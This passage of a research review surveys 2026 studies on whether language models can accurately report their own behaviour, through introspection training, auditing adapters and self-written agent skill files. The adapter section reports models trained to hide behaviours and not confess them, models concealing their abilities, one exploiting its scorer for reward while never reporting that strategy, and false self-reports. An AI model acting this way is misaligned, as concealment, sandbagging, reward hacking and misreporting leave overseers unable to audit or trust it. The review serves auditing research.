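Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with and without a hint, then trained it to answer the question "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The correct answers came from the original recordings and never changed. In effect, the training minimised

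$$\text{error in the explanations} + \lambda \times \text{change in behavior},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior.

The model's behavior drifted during training anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. Training on a recording of those answers would teach it to write that removing the hint would change its answer to B. After training, it might answer B either way. It would then report no change if it had learned to describe itself, but would still report a change if it had only learned to imitate the recordings.

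When the two disagreed, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues ran the same test on judgments about whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong, where explanations matched the new behavior in 82% of disagreements, and on refusals of potentially harmful requests, where they matched it in 63%. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the behavior drifted further, and explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

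Guo and colleagues think the explanations came to reuse the computation behind the answers. To test this, they swapped activations between pairs of questions, one position at a time, and measured how much each swap changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with $\lambda$ at zero. This comes close to showing that the explanations are grounded.

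The strongest evidence came from nonsense questions about invented subjects. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to these questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones, but gave it no explanations for its nonsense answers. It then correctly explained its behavior on 90.5% of the nonsense questions and 79.8% of new ones. A model with the explanation training but not the nonsense training did no better than chance at predicting this behavior. The explanations also changed to match the model's new behavior after ordinary further training on warm, empathetic conversations, which tend to make models more sycophantic.

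The training labels can describe a different model. Labels from Llama agreed with Qwen's behavior on only 53% of questions, yet Qwen trained on them still described itself better than it described Llama. But its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. With randomly corrupted labels, the effect disappeared once fewer than about 70% agreed with the model's current behavior.

These explanations are narrow because each model learned to describe only one kind of cue's effect, in fixed wording, on a question in front of it. The model may simply have worked out how it would answer without the hint, as Binder and colleagues suspect their models did. Training of that kind did little to improve the forecasts of general tendencies that Blandfort and Pawar tested.

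### Accuracy or a convincing style

The worry about style is more serious when nobody knows what the model has learned, because a fluent report then can't be checked against a known answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter for this situation. They trained known behaviors, such as playing down fire risks, into hundreds of copies of a model, and trained the adapter to make each copy describe its own behavior. They then attached the adapter to new models.

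The hardest test used 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors and not to confess them. An AI investigator identified the behavior 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. Larger models gained more from the training. On behaviors left out of the training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reported correctly 37.7% of the time with the adapter, and one with 14 billion did so 77.3% of the time. Without the adapter, models of every size stayed below 10%.

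The adapter had not been trained on the models it described, so fluency alone could not have produced these results. But some of the reports were false. With the adapter, two models that were hiding their abilities said so in 33.0% of replies, while models with other faults falsely said the same in 15.8%. Another model had learned habits for exploiting the system that scored it. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such habits, but it never reported the strategy behind them, which was to get a high score.

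Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found worse failures when they applied the same adapter to seven other hidden behaviors. It worked almost perfectly for some behaviors but almost never produced a correct report for others. In those cases the models still gave reports, and more than 95% of them described behaviors the models did not have. An auditor who saw only the reports could not have told the successes from the failures.

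Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model, using the data that taught it the hidden behavior. The training pushes the model's activations, while it answers questions about itself, towards the pattern this data produces. This method led to some correct reports for all seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. When they used a random pattern with similar properties, the correct reports disappeared. This control directly addresses the objection about style, because the questions and the form of the answers stayed the same.

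Each control rules out a different way a model could appear to report its strategy without actually doing so. Choosing the weights at random rules out reports based on common sense, and the original model's reports confirm that it could not have guessed the weights. Changing the behavior while keeping the training answers fixed rules out a model that only repeats those answers. To detect a model that always reports some learned behavior, a tester needs to measure how often models without the behavior falsely report it. Reports that sound more convincing don't rule out any of these possibilities.

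Most of these experiments are also limited because researchers deliberately instilled the behavior. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to ordinary use by collecting 213 publicly available models that other people had fine-tuned, often for unrelated purposes. The team measured whether each model had become more or less likely to help with harmful requests, and trained adapters to report the change. The adapters worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm, so reports can cover side effects that nobody intended.

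A bank's model may have learned its bias against a postcode long before anyone trained it to report anything. Shenoy and colleagues tested this case with two hidden behaviors. Models reported a behavior in 22% to 26% of replies when they acquired it after the researchers had trained the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when it was already present in the model on which the researchers trained the adapter. Without the adapter, the models never reported either behavior.

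## Do strategies that models write down work as instructions?

We can test a model's account of its strategy by having another session use it. An *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser, writes a playbook for a certain kind of task. A fresh session of the same model, with no other memory of the earlier session, then reads the playbook and attempts the task. If the playbook captures what makes the agent succeed, the second session should do better than one without a playbook. Testers need tasks whose results they can score, but they don't need access to the model's activations.

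Such files are already common. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skill files in public sources, typically about 1,200 tokens long.

### Instructions written before the task

SkillsBench has 87 tasks, such as identifying flood risks from river data, and a program checks each result. Every task comes with expert-curated skill files, which cover that type of problem without revealing the answer.

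Li and colleagues also tested three agents with skills that the agents wrote themselves. They ran two separate sessions for each task. In the first, an agent received the task and Anthropic's guide to writing skills, but no expert skills. It was told to write skill files for a fresh agent and not to solve the task. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those files. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed, with the change from having no skills in brackets.

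| Skills available | Opus 4.7 (in Claude Code) | GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (in Gemini CLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 46.8 | 36.0 |
| Written by the agent | 34.9 (−8.1) | 35.5 (−11.3) | 24.5 (−11.5) |
| Curated by experts | 61.2 (+18.2) | 66.5 (+19.7) | 60.8 (+24.8) |

Li and colleagues report that Opus ran at a higher effort setting with self-written skills ("max") than without skills ("high"). Extra effort should normally help, so the true loss may be larger than 8.1 points. The other two models each ran at the same setting with and without skills.

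Bad advice explains only part of the loss. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent never opened or mentioned the files, so their content can't have affected the result. It is unclear why scores would drop by 11 points if the files went unread. Missing runs could account for at most about 1 point of the loss for Codex and 3 for Gemini. The examined runs were extreme cases, so agents may have read the files more often in the other runs. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the run. In one case, the first session produced a correct solution in a temporary folder, but the run ended before the second session produced anything.

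Some files misled the agents that read them. For a task about a 3D scan, one agent confidently warned that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The second agent ran the script without question and got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert skill had warned against this assumption, but Li and colleagues' test later accepted the millimetre reading too, so the error is less clear-cut than it seemed. The best self-written skill was also a poor example of a reusable strategy, because it listed the specific faults in one program and was effectively an answer key.

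The figures for expert skills are favourable because reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference and took skills only from the top quarter by quality. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) reports weaker results from a study of instruction files for coding agents by Lulla and colleagues, in which automatically generated files gave no improvement and human-written ones gave only marginal gains.

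A test in finance largely avoids the problem of unread files. In *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), agents wrote skills and used them in the same session, loading them 97.7% of the time. Self-written skills raised the average score by 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance, while skills curated by experts raised it by 16.2. But the curated packages also contained working code. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), which reports the same figures, says the gains were largest where the package supplied code for the calculation. Scores rose by 27.8 points for constructing portfolios, compared with 5.4 for analysing company accounts. Some of the curated skills' advantage therefore came from better tools rather than better descriptions.

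In both tests, the agent wrote its instructions before it had completed the task. It could draw on its general knowledge, but the session that read the file already had that knowledge, so there was little reason to expect the instructions to help much. A playbook based on experience can include information that the session reading it doesn't have.

### Lessons from experience

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied playbooks that agents build up as they work. In the main method, the agent attempts some tasks, reads the records, and adds short lessons to its playbook. It also marks whether each lesson it used was helpful or harmful. For each of eleven combinations of model, task type and feedback, the researchers had the agent build three playbooks from the same tasks in different orders.

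In one of the best results, a playbook raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B on household tasks in a text game from 74.9% to 97.5%. But on tasks that involved operating apps, another playbook lowered the same model's score by 69.6 points. With more detailed feedback on the app tasks, the three playbooks scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 without a playbook. Only the order of the tasks and the randomness of the model's output differed between them. Measurement error can't explain such large gaps, since retesting a playbook changed its score by at most 5 points.

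The agent did not identify which of its lessons were harmful. In one playbook, it wrote that it should always give a concrete answer when marking a task as complete, but many of the tasks expected no answer. With this and similar rules in the prompt, the model gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The agent tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It had evidence that it had followed the rule, but none of how the same task would have gone without it.

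To make that comparison, Pham and colleagues sorted each playbook's lessons into eight blocks and included each block at random on half of a set of practice tasks. If $y$ is success on a task and $z_j$ is 1 when block $j$ is included and 0 when it is not, the block's effect is

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 0].$$

They kept the blocks with a positive effect, then used new practice tasks to choose between the shortened playbooks, the full ones and no playbook. Average success was 66.9 with this method, 55.5 with the full playbook, 54.1 with no playbook, and 53.8 when the agent chose which lessons to keep. The method needs many practice tasks with quick, reliable scores, so it would be hard for a bank to use if it had to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

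A lesson can also be wrong because the agent was unlucky. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) invented 256 recurring tasks, each with a choice between two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson. A fresh session was then given the lesson and the full record of past results, and chose a tool for the next run. Across eleven models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it had an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

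Some of those choices were defensible, because a recent failure can indicate a current fault. With a statement in the record that failures were independent, the estimated effect was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 without it. The request for a lesson also contributed to the worse choices. When a neutral instruction let the model write that nothing needed to change, the model chose the worse tool in only 3.1% of sessions.

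Agents learn more reliably from success. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned sets of five earlier runs into skill files. They also tested *workflow memory*, a cleaned-up record of the steps in the same runs. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Benchmark and model | No earlier runs | Record of five successes | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
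|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.3-Codex | 59.4 | 44.5 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 | 62.3 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| SkillsBench, GPT-5.3-Codex | 50.8 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 55.2 | 74.3 | 41.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex | 53.9 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 43.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 53.1 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

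Skills from successful runs helped in every row, and skills from failed runs always hurt. So models can write useful instructions, at least when something outside the model has identified which attempts worked.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of written notes more directly by editing them. They left thirteen agents to explore a simulated island for 30 hours, resetting their sessions every hour so that only the agents' files carried over. Afterwards, these agents generally did better than inexperienced ones on set tasks, such as building a tall tower. Deleting the notes on a technique made agents worse at the task that required it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. The notes therefore caused some of the later success, but this doesn't show that the notes accurately described how the agents worked when they wrote them.

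### What repeated rewriting removes

Models also revise instructions that people wrote, often without testing the result. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite skills written by experts thirty times. Each time, they asked the model to find problems and improve the skill, but gave it no tasks or results to learn from. The same model then used the rewritten skill. On SkillsBench, the pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and 14.6 after thirty, and every model ended up doing worse than it had with the original skills.

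To find out what the rewrites had lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. They divided the expert's text into items, such as paragraphs and list entries, and had another model judge which of the ten skills contained each item. The rewrites were much more likely to keep items that the model would have written without the expert's text. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten skills remained, compared with 23.1% of those found in none.

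Suppose a bank's expert writes that staff should average three years of income for self-employed applicants, but exclude any year with parental leave. Several rewrites might turn this into advice to check income carefully. The new sentence is true and reads well, but any model could have written it without the expert.

Guo and colleagues then restored the lost items to see which ones mattered. The table gives average pass rates or accuracy in percent.

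| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Restored: items the model sometimes writes itself | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Restored: items the model did not write itself | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| Restored: all lost items | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On all three benchmarks, restoring the items that the model did not write itself helped more than restoring the others. Adding the rest made little further difference, so the benefit did not come simply from having more text. On the medical calculations, models scored 81.1% with no skill and lower with the rewritten skills.

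This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that skills mostly help agents follow a reliable procedure (65.7% of the cases they classified) and rarely supply missing knowledge (4.5%). But many of the skills they studied came from models' own runs, so those skills would contain little that the models could not produce themselves. An expert can add facts and exceptions that a model would leave out.

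### What human experts leave out

Human experts also write incomplete instructions. In *cognitive task analysis*, an interviewer asks experts structured questions to draw out the knowledge and decisions behind a skilled task. Researchers can then compare the answers with what experts describe unprompted.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a tube that carries blood past a damaged section of artery. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. A structured interview with one surgeon produced a more complete and accurate description than the unaided accounts of several surgeons.

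*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar result for cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. Three experts taught the procedure on video, and researchers compared their teaching with a list of 46 steps based on interviews with other surgeons. On average, the experts omitted 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In a later interview, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after structured questions.

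These samples are very small, and the second study's list had only five decisions, but the figures fit a wider pattern. In a description of a course on the method, Yates, Feldon and Clark say that experts omit about 70% of decisions. Feldon (2007) reviewed earlier research and concluded that such omissions and errors hinder students, and that instruction based on structured interviews works better. The usual explanation for the omissions is that practice makes decisions automatic, as Ericsson and Simon would predict. Experts can also misdescribe what they do. *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) found that researchers' explanations of how they designed experiments and analysed data were largely inaccurate.

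An expert's incomplete instructions may still help a model more than they help a student. A capable model can already do most of the ordinary steps, so the instructions only need to cover the rest. The expert skills in SkillsBench had also passed review, and many came with scripts, so they don't represent what an expert would write unaided.

### A true account and a useful instruction

A strategy that a model writes down can help whoever reads it even if the model doesn't use that strategy itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 is false, but anyone who follows that method carefully will get the right sum.

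A file can help when its content hardly matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as rules curated by experts. According to *Cortex* (2026), the comparison covered tasks that the agent solved only some of the time, and the researchers concluded that having rules mattered far more than their content. So when a playbook improves performance, testers should also try an unrelated file of similar length before crediting the playbook's content. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench lacks such a control.

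True accounts can also make poor instructions. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the record of five successful runs matched what the agent had done more closely than the skill file did, but it included detours and abandoned attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2, the record lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate by 15 points, while the skill file raised it by 16. Completeness can also be a drawback. Expert skills of standard length raised SkillsBench pass rates by 21.5 points, but the longest ones raised them by only 0.7, although just five tasks had skills that long. Some sound expert methods made agents less successful because they were too elaborate for the task or replaced a simpler approach that would have worked.

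An instruction's usefulness also depends on which model reads it. *Cortex* describes an experiment in which guidance tuned on one model improved that model's results but more than halved a second model's success rate. Each result for the second model came from a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Suppose a bank's model has been refusing applicants partly because of their postcodes, and writes a playbook with the rule "decline if debts exceed 40% of income". The rule is a false account of the model's past decisions, but as an instruction it might make future decisions fairer and more consistent. If later sessions follow the rule, it will describe their decisions accurately. They may not follow it, since Haiku often departed from a rule it had just restated in the poker games. If the model had instead written that it treats applicants from one district as risky, the account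 would be true, but the bank should not want any session to follow it.

If the bank judges the playbook only by whether decisions improve, it will prefer the false account and learn nothing about why the model refused earlier applicants. To test whether the playbook describes the model's strategy accurately, the bank should check whether a reader who follows it reproduces the original decisions, including the bad ones. A fresh session of the same model might repeat those decisions whatever the playbook says, so the bank should use a different model. It should run the old applications through that model with and without the playbook, and see whether the playbook makes it refuse more of the applicants the original model refused.
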